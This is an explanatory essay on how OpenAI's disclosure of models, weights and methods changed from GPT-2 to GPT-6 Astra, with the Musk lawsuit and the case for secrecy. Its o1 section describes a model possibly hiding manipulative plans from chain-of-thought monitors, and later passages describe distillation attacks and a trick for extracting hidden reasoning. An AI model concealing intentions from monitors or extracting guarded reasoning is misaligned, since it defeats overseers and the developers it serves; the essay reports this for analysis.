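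In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own 1.5-billion-weight copy of GPT-2. They trained it on a dataset they had rebuilt from OpenAI's description, and estimated that the training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI had withheld the weights but published most of the method, so it could delay a copy by only a few months.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 percent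 of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

These findings don't settle whether the delay was worthwhile, because the strongest version was not public for most of the nine months and some use for propaganda might have gone unnoticed. But the small difference in credibility suggests that by November, withholding the last version protected little. Even then, OpenAI did not release the training dataset.

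### GPT-3 and the paid API

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3 in a 75-page paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The model had 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. The paper gave the number of layers, the width of the network, the learning rates and the batch sizes for eight models of different sizes. It also gave the training mix, which was 60 percent filtered web pages from Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), 22 percent pages linked from Reddit, and the rest Wikipedia and two collections of books.

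A reader could even check the figures against each other. Training a model of this type takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token of text. GPT-3 saw 300 billion tokens, so its training compute should have been about

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 GPT-3 paper, lists the training compute for the largest model as 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations. OpenAI did not release the dataset, and the paper identifies the book collections only as "Books1" and "Books2", so outsiders still don't know exactly what was in them.

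OpenAI also kept the weights private. On 11 June 2020 it announced an API through which customers could pay to use its models, and gave three reasons for not open-sourcing them. It said that the income would help pay for its research, that few organisations besides big companies could run such large models anyway, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the API, which it couldn't do after releasing the weights. In September, Microsoft bought an exclusive licence to GPT-3 that gave it the underlying model, while everyone else had to use the API.

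OpenAI listed money first among its reasons, 15 months after writing that it would focus on new technology and not on products. Its argument about misuse was stronger than it had been for GPT-2, because GPT-3 cost far more to copy. Even so, OpenAI's paper had given competitors a large part of the method. Meta said it started from GPT-3's published design when it built OPT-175B, a model of the same size that it released to researchers in May 2022.

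OpenAI continued to publish detailed methods for some time after GPT-3. In early 2022 its researchers explained how they had used human ratings to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. In September it released the weights and code for Whisper, which transcribes speech, though not the 680,000 hours of recordings used to train it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November without a paper. In a short post, it said it had used the InstructGPT method with some changes to the data, starting from a model in the GPT-3.5 series. It did not describe that model's size or training.

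### GPT-4 and "we were wrong"

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a technical report of about 100 pages. "GPT-4 Technical Report" describes the model as a transformer trained on public data and data licensed from others, and then trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size and any other detail of the architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. The report gives much more detail on exam results, benchmark scores and risks.

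OpenAI did describe one important piece of research in the report. Before GPT-4 had finished training, its researchers predicted how well the model would end up predicting text. They trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to the results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the model's average error in predicting text, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants that the researchers estimated. The smaller models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve still predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. But OpenAI scaled the compute axis of its chart so that GPT-4 equalled 1, and did not publish the constants. Readers could see that the forecast worked, but not how much compute GPT-4 used. OpenAI had published enough about GPT-3 for readers to calculate its training compute themselves.

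OpenAI said it would share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Under this new arrangement, selected outsiders might learn details that OpenAI withheld from other scientists.

Sutskever was more direct than the report in an interview with James Vincent of The Verge the next day. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build and that many companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. Asked why OpenAI had abandoned its earlier approach to sharing research, he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, open-sourcing it made no sense, and that everybody would see this within a few years.

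The second half of that answer matches what he told Musk in January 2016, except that at the time he expected safety to be the reason for closing. When OpenAI did close, he ranked competition first. That ranking is probably more reliable than the report, which gives the two reasons together, because it didn't flatter the company.

Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic AI, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about what was in the training set. He argued that people who decide where to use a model need to know what it was trained on to understand what biases it may have picked up.

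### o1 and the hidden chain of thought

Until OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024, its users could read everything that its language models wrote in reply to them. OpenAI trained o1 to write a long chain of thought before answering, and did not show users the full chain. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent.

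OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1. It published charts in which o1's score rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but the compute axes had no numbers. In the o1 system card, it listed public data, data from partners and datasets made in-house. It did not describe the problems used for training or how it rewarded the model's answers.

OpenAI also hid the chain of thought from users and showed them a summary written by a model. Its main argument was that monitoring the chain of thought might reveal that a model was planning to manipulate someone, but only if the model was free to write down what it was "thinking". Training the model to keep this text polite and compliant might teach it to leave out the incriminating parts. Without such training, the text might contain things that OpenAI did not want to show users. OpenAI said it had weighed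 user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

Other companies could have used the raw text of the model's reasoning for distillation, training their own models on it. OpenAI published a handful of full examples at launch but kept the rest hidden. Ars Technica reported that users who tried to get the model to reveal its reasoning received emails threatening to withdraw their access. OpenAI also charged developers for the hidden text at the same rate as the visible answer. Simon Willison, an independent programmer who writes about language models, objected that he could no longer see how a complex prompt had produced its result.

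The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train the chain of thought to look acceptable, but a weaker reason to hide it from developers. OpenAI could have given them the raw text with a warning, as it did with its next open-weight models.

### The return of open weights in 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 and let users read its chain of thought. Altman was asked on Reddit at the end of the month whether OpenAI would release some weights. He replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new strategy wasn't the company's highest priority.

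On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. The licence lets anyone use, alter and sell them. Their model card gives the kind of architectural detail that OpenAI had last published for GPT-3. The larger model has 117 billion weights arranged as a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network, called experts, process each token. Each layer has 128 experts and uses four for each token, so about 5.1 billion weights are active at a time. OpenAI reported that training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s.

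The card gives much less detail about data and training. OpenAI wrote that it had used "trillions of tokens" of text, with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, and had filtered out some dangerous biological and chemical material. It didn't list the sources, their proportions or the exact number of tokens. It said its reinforcement learning used techniques similar to those behind o3, a closed model whose techniques it had never published. It didn't release the training code or the base models from before post-training. As a result, outsiders can't rebuild gpt-oss, though they can run it, modify it and study its architecture.

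Users can read the whole chain of thought. OpenAI said it had not trained this text directly, and advised developers not to show it to their own users without filtering. To test what a malicious user might do with the weights, OpenAI's researchers trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. None reached the level OpenAI classes as "High" risk, and the company took this as support for the release.

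These models were good but not OpenAI's best. OpenAI rated the larger one close to o4-mini, a small reasoning model released in April, and launched GPT-5 two days after releasing them. The *GPT-5 System Card* explained that a router sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and that OpenAI trained the router partly on how often users switched between the two. It didn't give the size of either model. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models adapted from gpt-oss that sort content according to a safety policy written by the user. OpenAI was willing to publish weights again, but not those of its leading product.

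### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's return to open weights did not extend to its frontier model GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". According to its contents list, the model's system card has about a page on method and around 50 pages on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model. The passage on method does not give the architecture, the number of weights or the training compute.

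OpenAI discloses more about safety training. According to the card, an automated attacker called GPT-Red produced hostile instructions during training so that Astra would learn to resist them. The company also reports that it improved the model's behaviour through changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning. OpenAI had predicted in its Charter that it would reduce its traditional publishing and share more safety research.

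OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form required by the European Union, gives the most specific account of the data. Besides text, OpenAI used more than 1 billion images and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. It collected web data from about March 2013 to May 2026. It also trained on conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, subject to users' privacy settings, and on material written by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and some unnamed models. The summary names only one dataset, Common Crawl. It doesn't name the partners who supplied private data or give the share of any source, so readers can't tell how much of the training data was AI-written.

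OpenAI revealed a little more to journalists. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company used more than 100,000 GPUs at its site in Texas and that other AI models played a significant part in supervising the training. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* adds that Nvidia's chief executive said the chips were from its Grace Blackwell generation. These details are not enough to calculate the training compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run. OpenAI did not disclose the last two.

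The table compares what OpenAI officially disclosed about six of its models.

| Model | Architecture and size | Training data | Training compute | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Published | Selection method described, dataset withheld | Not given | Released in stages |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Published | Proportions given, dataset withheld | Published | Withheld |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Transformer, size withheld | Public and licensed data | Withheld | Withheld |
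| o1 (2024) | Not given | Broad categories | Not given | Withheld |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Published | Subjects and "trillions of tokens" | Chip-hours given | Released |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Not given | Categories and size ranges | Approximate number of chips only | Withheld |

OpenAI has since put more effort into keeping the chain of thought secret. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the system card listed stronger protection against unauthorised distillation among its main safety points, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Three days later, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post on how it stops others from extracting the reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, attacks that tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra.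 *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, from Asianet Newsable, reports that the rate for reasoning in the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

The company now presents this secrecy mainly as a safety measure, because a copied model might have the original's abilities without its protections. In an internal OpenAI study, models trained on exact chains of thought generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries, and kept an advantage after further reinforcement learning. The result supports the safety case for hiding the raw text, and also shows how much a competitor could gain from reading it. In 2024, OpenAI had listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the text.

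## Did OpenAI break a promise to be open?

OpenAI's leaders said in interviews in 2015 that everyone would get whatever it developed, and OpenAI did not keep that promise. Its founding legal document also committed it to open source, but in a heavily qualified sentence, and OpenAI removed the words "open source" in 2020. No court has decided whether OpenAI also broke a legally enforceable promise. When Musk brought the matter to trial in 2026, the jury found that he had sued too late.

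### The certificate of incorporation

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before its public launch. Such a certificate creates a corporation under state law and, for a charity, sets the purposes its money must serve. Article Third gives OpenAI's specific purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology. The article also states that this technology "will benefit the public" and that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

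The commitment to benefit the public is unqualified, but the commitment to open source is only to "seek" it. OpenAI had to try, so it could comply without releasing any particular model, though probably not if it decided never to release anything. "When applicable" is even vaguer, because the certificate doesn't define when open-sourcing applies or name anyone to decide. Directors who thought a release was dangerous could also argue that it wouldn't be "for the public benefit". The clause covers technology, not research papers. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes a founding commitment to let others use OpenAI's models, code and research freely, which is much more than OpenAI wrote.

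The clause gets more of its force from being in Article Third than from its wording. Article Fourth limits the corporation to the purposes in Article Third, and Article Fifth "irrevocably" dedicates its property to them. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which legal scholars, former OpenAI employees and others opposed the company's restructuring, cites a Delaware ruling that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it.

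According to the letter's notes, Delaware courts follow a clause's plain meaning and look at outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous. California courts consider such evidence if it supports a meaning that the words could reasonably have. "When applicable" is probably ambiguous enough for courts in either state to consider the founders' emails, which would help OpenAI. Less than a month after the filing, Sutskever told Musk that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk agreed.

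The clause was also easy to change, because the directors it bound could rewrite it. Under OpenAI's bylaws, they were the corporation's only members, and the members voted on amendments to the certificate.

### How the wording changed

They did so in April 2020. OpenAI (2025) gives that month in a court filing that quotes both versions, and Not for Private Gain gives the exact date as 23 April. KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial put the change in 2022, but that date comes from a reporter's summary of a lawyer's speech, so the court filing is better evidence.

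The amended certificate states OpenAI's purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The corporation now "will seek to distribute" the resulting technology "for the public benefit when applicable". The amendment replaced "open source" with "distribute" but kept the qualifications "will seek to" and "when applicable". A company can distribute technology by selling access to it, and OpenAI announced its paid API seven weeks later.

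By then OpenAI had already dropped a similar statement from its tax returns. American charities describe their mission each year on a form that the tax authority can use to judge whether they still deserve their exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the versions for 2016 to 2024:

| Tax year | Mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI wants to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" and to help the world build safe AI |
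| 2018 | The words on open sharing, and on building AI as part of a larger community, are gone |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy" safe AI |
| 2022 | OpenAI adds that its AI "safely" benefits humanity |
| 2024 | One sentence remains, on ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The return for 2018, the year of the Charter, no longer included the words on open sharing. OpenAI may have written that return well into 2019, since an officer did not sign the return for 2019, OpenAI's *Form 990* (2020), until November 2020. Saying that one "wants" to share is also weaker than the certificate's promise to seek to do so.

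Charity law limits how freely a charity can change its purposes. Chan Loui and Horwitz argue in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* that a charity may abandon the purposes governing its assets only in extraordinary circumstances. They were objecting to OpenAI's later plan to restructure, but the principle may also apply to the 2020 amendment. OpenAI received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, and for most of that time its certificate still mentioned open source. Whether that money remained tied to the old clause depends on whether open-sourcing was one of the charity's purposes or only a means of benefiting the public, which OpenAI could replace with another.

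OpenAI's conduct is hardest to defend in the months just before the amendment. Its certificate still committed it to seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". In July 2019 it gave Microsoft an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one of its models, and agreed that the model could not be open source during that year. The contract appears in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI also moved "substantially all" of the non-profit's intellectual property to the for-profit company it created in 2019. But it released the full GPT-2 that November, so it had not given up on open source altogether, and it could argue that "when applicable" allowed an exception for a deal that paid for its research.

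### Musk's claim

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and filed a federal case with 26 claims in August. The federal court dismissed his claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract, and in October 2025 he dropped his claim that it had broken an implied one. When the trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026, he was no longer alleging a contract to keep OpenAI open.

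Musk's main claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Such a trust arises when a donor gives property for a charitable purpose and shows an intention to create a trust. Musk had donated about $38 million, including $12.7 million for rent. He said he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit.

OpenAI answered that Musk had made ordinary gifts for its general purposes, which don't create a trust. In its 2025 motion, OpenAI pointed out that his cash had passed through Y Combinator's charity and through donor-advised funds, where donors give up ownership of the money and can only recommend where it goes. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts recorded no restricted donations.

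Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because the existence of a trust "remains a toss-up". In January 2026 she sent the case to trial. She ruled that a donor's terms could create a trust even if they matched what the charity already intended to do, as a gift to a hospital for medical research can. There was a genuine dispute over whether Musk had set the two terms. Her summary of OpenAI's founding quoted the open-source clause but left out the words "when applicable".

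### The evidence on openness

Musk told the jury that "open" meant open source. He also said in a pretrial deposition that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that Altman and Brockman wanted "a closed-source maximum-profit entity". He said he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that it would remain a non-profit, open-source organisation.

The best independent support for Musk's view came from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. In March 2018, after hearing that Altman was planning a commercial venture, Scott wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded "an open effort" so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". The email is good evidence of how an informed outsider understood OpenAI, but weaker evidence of what Musk had required, since Scott testified that he had never spoken to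 Musk.

The most damaging documents for OpenAI concern its non-profit status. After Brockman and Altman had reassured Musk that they would keep the non-profit, Brockman wrote in his private notes in November 2017 that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". The notes quoted in the January order don't mention publishing or source code. According to KTVU, Musk's lawyer Steve Molo also focused his closing argument on the non-profit and the defendants' personal gains.

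OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that no document supported Musk's story and that nobody had placed restrictions on his donations. Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, testified that he had not heard of any conditions. Eddy also asked why Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI, as a for-profit if he believed that AGI required an open-source non-profit. This is a fair point about his sincerity in 2023, but it doesn't establish what he and the other founders agreed in 2015. OpenAI had stronger evidence in the 2016 emails, in which Musk twice accepted that it would become less open.

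Eddy also defended the amended certificate. According to KTVU, she argued that OpenAI had made the change publicly and had stopped being open source so that it "would not accelerate competitors' progress". This is a reporter's paraphrase of a lawyer, but it matches the main reason Sutskever gave in 2023 for withholding GPT-4's details. The defence is awkward for a charity, because slowing competitors benefits the public only if the public is better off with OpenAI ahead, which OpenAI would have to show separately.

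No single document settled the dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun" text or contract after two weeks of testimony, and the judge remarked that the case came down to whom the jurors believed. The lawsuit made public Brockman's notes, the terms of the Microsoft deal, and many of the founders' emails. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the trial included hundreds of pieces of evidence. Some of the record remains secret, including long passages blacked out in the public copy of OpenAI's 2025 motion.

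### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the legal deadlines for his claims. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed along with them.

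The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether open source was one of its terms, or whether OpenAI had breached it. So neither OpenAI nor Musk can cite the verdict to settle whether OpenAI promised openness.

The deadlines were a particular problem for any complaint about openness. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off for the first count, the charitable trust claim, as August 2021. Musk argued that he didn't discover the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. But in September 2020, when Microsoft licensed GPT-3, he wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open". This was his clearest public complaint about closed research, and it was also good evidence that he had waited too long. If the three-year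 limit ran from that remark, it expired in September 2023, five months before he first sued.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. International Business Times Australia later described the appeal as under way and expected the court to take it up in late 2026 or 2027. It is separate from xAI's trade secrets appeal, in which xAI filed its opening brief in August 2026, as MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reported. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk's appeal would be difficult because timing was a factual question and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. Even if he won the appeal, he would still have to prove that the trust existed.

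### The attorneys general's conditions

State attorneys general can enforce a charity's purposes without having donated to it. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on conditions, not to object to OpenAI turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. They could have asked for more openness, but the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) doesn't require OpenAI to publish any research, code or weights.

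Several of the memorandum's terms favour the closed arrangement. It keeps the non-profit's mission "as currently codified" in its certificate, which is the 2020 version without "open source". It requires the new company to publish the Charter, in which OpenAI predicted that it would publish less. The company must also give the non-profit access to its advanced research when the non-profit reasonably needs it, but in a way that will "preserve the value of the intellectual property". This term helps the non-profit's directors learn about OpenAI's methods but keeps those methods from everyone else.

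Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, stressed "primacy for safety and security" when she announced the agreement, according to Delaware News (2025). Her conditions largely match California's, as the clause-by-clause notes in Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) show. Both states require OpenAI to report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. This is the closest either state came to requiring disclosure, and OpenAI could comply without describing how it trains a model.

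The first such report had not yet come out in September 2026, when Not for Private Gain (2026) listed eight subjects it should cover. They include the safety committee's powers, directors' conflicts of interest, and how OpenAI would carry out its promise to help a safer rival. The list doesn't include publishing research or releasing models.

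## Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

Companies have a strong commercial reason and a plausible safety reason to hide their training recipes, but neither is much of a reason to hide a model's size or a record of what has gone wrong with it. Defenders of secrecy argue that rivals copy published methods and train on a model's outputs, that copyright owners sue over training data, that criminals and hostile states could use the methods, and that openness speeds up the AI race, leaving less time for safety.

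### Rivals copy published methods

A training method costs much more to find than to copy, because developers try many ideas that fail, and a rival who reads the finished paper can skip those failures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that most of the computing power AI companies pay for goes to experiments. Publishing the results therefore lets competitors benefit for free from the developer's largest computing expense.

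Published ideas do spread quickly. Gated Delta Networks, a more efficient alternative to the transformer's usual attention mechanism, appeared in late 2024, with much of the work done by academics. By July 2026 a related design was in Kimi K3, a frontier model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as Nathan Lambert recounts in his newsletter Interconnects. DeepSeek's recipe spread even faster. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) recalls early doubts that poorer Chinese start-ups could replicate DeepSeek's January 2025 work on R1. Moonshot had done so by July 2025, and three other Chinese developers followed.

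But unpublished methods also spread. Researchers change jobs and gossip, and once a laboratory knows that something works, it can justify spending heavily to find out how. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. OpenAI kept quiet about how it trained o1, yet DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1's preview. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

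A rival may also gain less from a stolen recipe than the secrecy suggests. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log C + period + developer + model

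Here y is the score and C is the training compute. The "period" term captures progress shared across the field, the "developer" term captures whatever makes one company consistently more efficient than another, and the last term captures what is specific to a single model. Secret methods should show up mainly in the developer term. That term explained 14 to 34 percent of the variation in scores, depending on which models the researchers included, so companies do seem to have secrets worth keeping. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Proprietary techniques mattered much more for small, cheap models.

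This result has limits. The frontier estimate compares the best model of the first period with GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute, so compute was bound to account for most of the difference. Methods could still explain most of the difference between two laboratories with similar numbers of chips. The developer term also includes the effects of good data and the use of stronger models as teachers, as well as clever algorithms.

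The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how long an advantage lasts. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public benchmarks overstate how well open models perform. These estimates don't directly measure how fast methods leak, because a competitor can reach the same score with a different method, or can know the method but lack the chips to use it.

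### What a secret method is worth

As an illustration, suppose a developer and its rival each spend $100 million a month on training, and the developer finds a method that cuts the cost of training any given model by 20 percent. The rival catches up in two months if the developer publishes the method, and in nine if the developer keeps it secret.

The developer saves $20 million a month in both cases. Secrecy only makes the rival go without the same saving for longer:

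value of secrecy = share saved × monthly spending × extra months

= 0.20 × $100 million × (9 − 2) = $140 million

So the rival has to spend an extra $140 million to keep up, and the total grows with every additional rival, which gives a company a good reason to say nothing. But secrecy quickly loses value if secrets leak. If the rival needs four months (about the time between o1 and R1) instead of nine, secrecy is worth only $40 million.

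For the public, the same $140 million is a cost, because the rival used that much in chips and electricity to achieve what it could have had for free if the developer had published its method. The public gets something in return only if the developer would not have done the research without the prospect of a lead, or if it uses the lead to make its model safer.

### Rivals train on a model's outputs

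Distillation lets a competitor benefit from a model without learning how its developer made it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

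In September 2026, America's National Security Agency, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further in a joint advisory, calling distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. China's commerce ministry replied that the technique was normal throughout the industry and that American developers had disclosed using it on Chinese models, as National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports.

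Chinese developers almost certainly distil American models, and they often say so themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice was in mainstream industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. How much they gain from it is less clear. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

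Epoch AI thinks distillation might make training several times more efficient, but describes the evidence as patchy. Much of it comes from models that learned from R1's outputs. On the AIME mathematics exam, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Distillation can therefore transfer much of a particular skill, but a very small model can't learn all of it. A competitor needs only about 4 billion tokens of text to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

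The strongest reply is Lambert's in Interconnects. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, he judged that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", because Moonshot had solved the same problems of scaling, data and architecture as the American laboratories. Moonshot said that a new architecture and better training and data recipes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor. Moonshot could not have learned a new architecture from Claude's answers. Still, Lambert was inferring this from K3's results and a visit to the company, while Anthropic was inferring the opposite from its own traffic. Anthropic also had an interest in its conclusion, since it supports chip export controls and cited the distillation campaigns as an argument for them.

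Even if the accusers are right, distillation justifies only limited secrecy. It is a reason to check who opens accounts and to hide a model's raw chain of thought, which is unusually good training material. It isn't a reason to hide the number of weights, the training compute or the sources of data, because a distiller doesn't need to know any of these.

Hiding the chain of thought is also only a partial defence. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. In November 2024, when OpenAI was already hiding the model's full reasoning, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 of o1's answers to build 10,750 training examples.

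A company can respond by not selling a capability. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it protected its intellectual property partly through "a careful process for which frontier capabilities to include in released models", according to Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*. Withholding a capability would work better than leaving details out of a technical report, but the public would know less about what the best models can do.

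### Copyright owners sue over training data

Developers rarely cite lawsuits as a reason for hiding their training data, but they have good cause to fear them. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued OpenAI and Meta, and both complaints drew on brief disclosures in the companies' own papers. The GPT-3 paper gave the sizes of two unidentified book collections, Books1 and Books2. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that Books2 held about 294,000 titles and argued that only pirate libraries offered so many. Against Meta, they cited the list of training data in the paper on its first LLaMA model.

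In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not.

Avoiding copyright claims is a real motive for secrecy, but it is a poor public justification. Secrecy shifts the burden from the company to authors by making it harder for them to discover that their work was used, but it doesn't affect whether the copying was lawful. It also stops protecting the company once a lawsuit is far enough along, because courts can order the company to produce evidence. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let authors' lawyers inspect its training data on a secured computer without internet access.

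Developers can fairly answer that the law is unsettled and that even a successful defence is expensive. A company that publishes its sources while its competitors don't will attract lawsuits that those competitors avoid. But this is a reason to require the same disclosures from every developer rather than to let them all disclose nothing.

### Criminals and hostile states could use the methods

The usual warnings about misuse concern weights, because someone who has them can remove a model's safeguards and run it privately. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put the most capable open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was six to seven months. So withholding weights probably gives defenders some time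 to prepare.

Withholding a pretraining recipe does much less to stop ordinary criminals, since they would still need chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars and people who could run them. Post-training is a more serious concern because it is far cheaper. A criminal group could download an open-weight model and apply a published recipe for improving its hacking skills. A developer can reasonably keep such a recipe private and still describe its general training.

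Hostile states are different, because they can afford to use a frontier recipe at full scale. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in his essay series Situational Awareness, where he argues that the secrets behind artificial general intelligence, including weights and "key algorithmic secrets", deserve the same protection as the blueprints of bombers and nuclear submarines. If he is right about how powerful the technology will become, a detailed technical report would greatly help a hostile government.

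But he complains that the laboratories were guarding these secrets like ordinary commercial software. Leaving a method out of a paper does not stop a spy who can get into the company's servers or recruit its staff. A laboratory with weak security may hide its methods from university researchers while foreign intelligence services read them, in which case secrecy hinders science without giving much protection.

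### Bostrom on openness and the race

The main theoretical paper on these questions is Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, mostly uses "openness" to mean promptly releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas. He reaches different conclusions for the near and the distant future.

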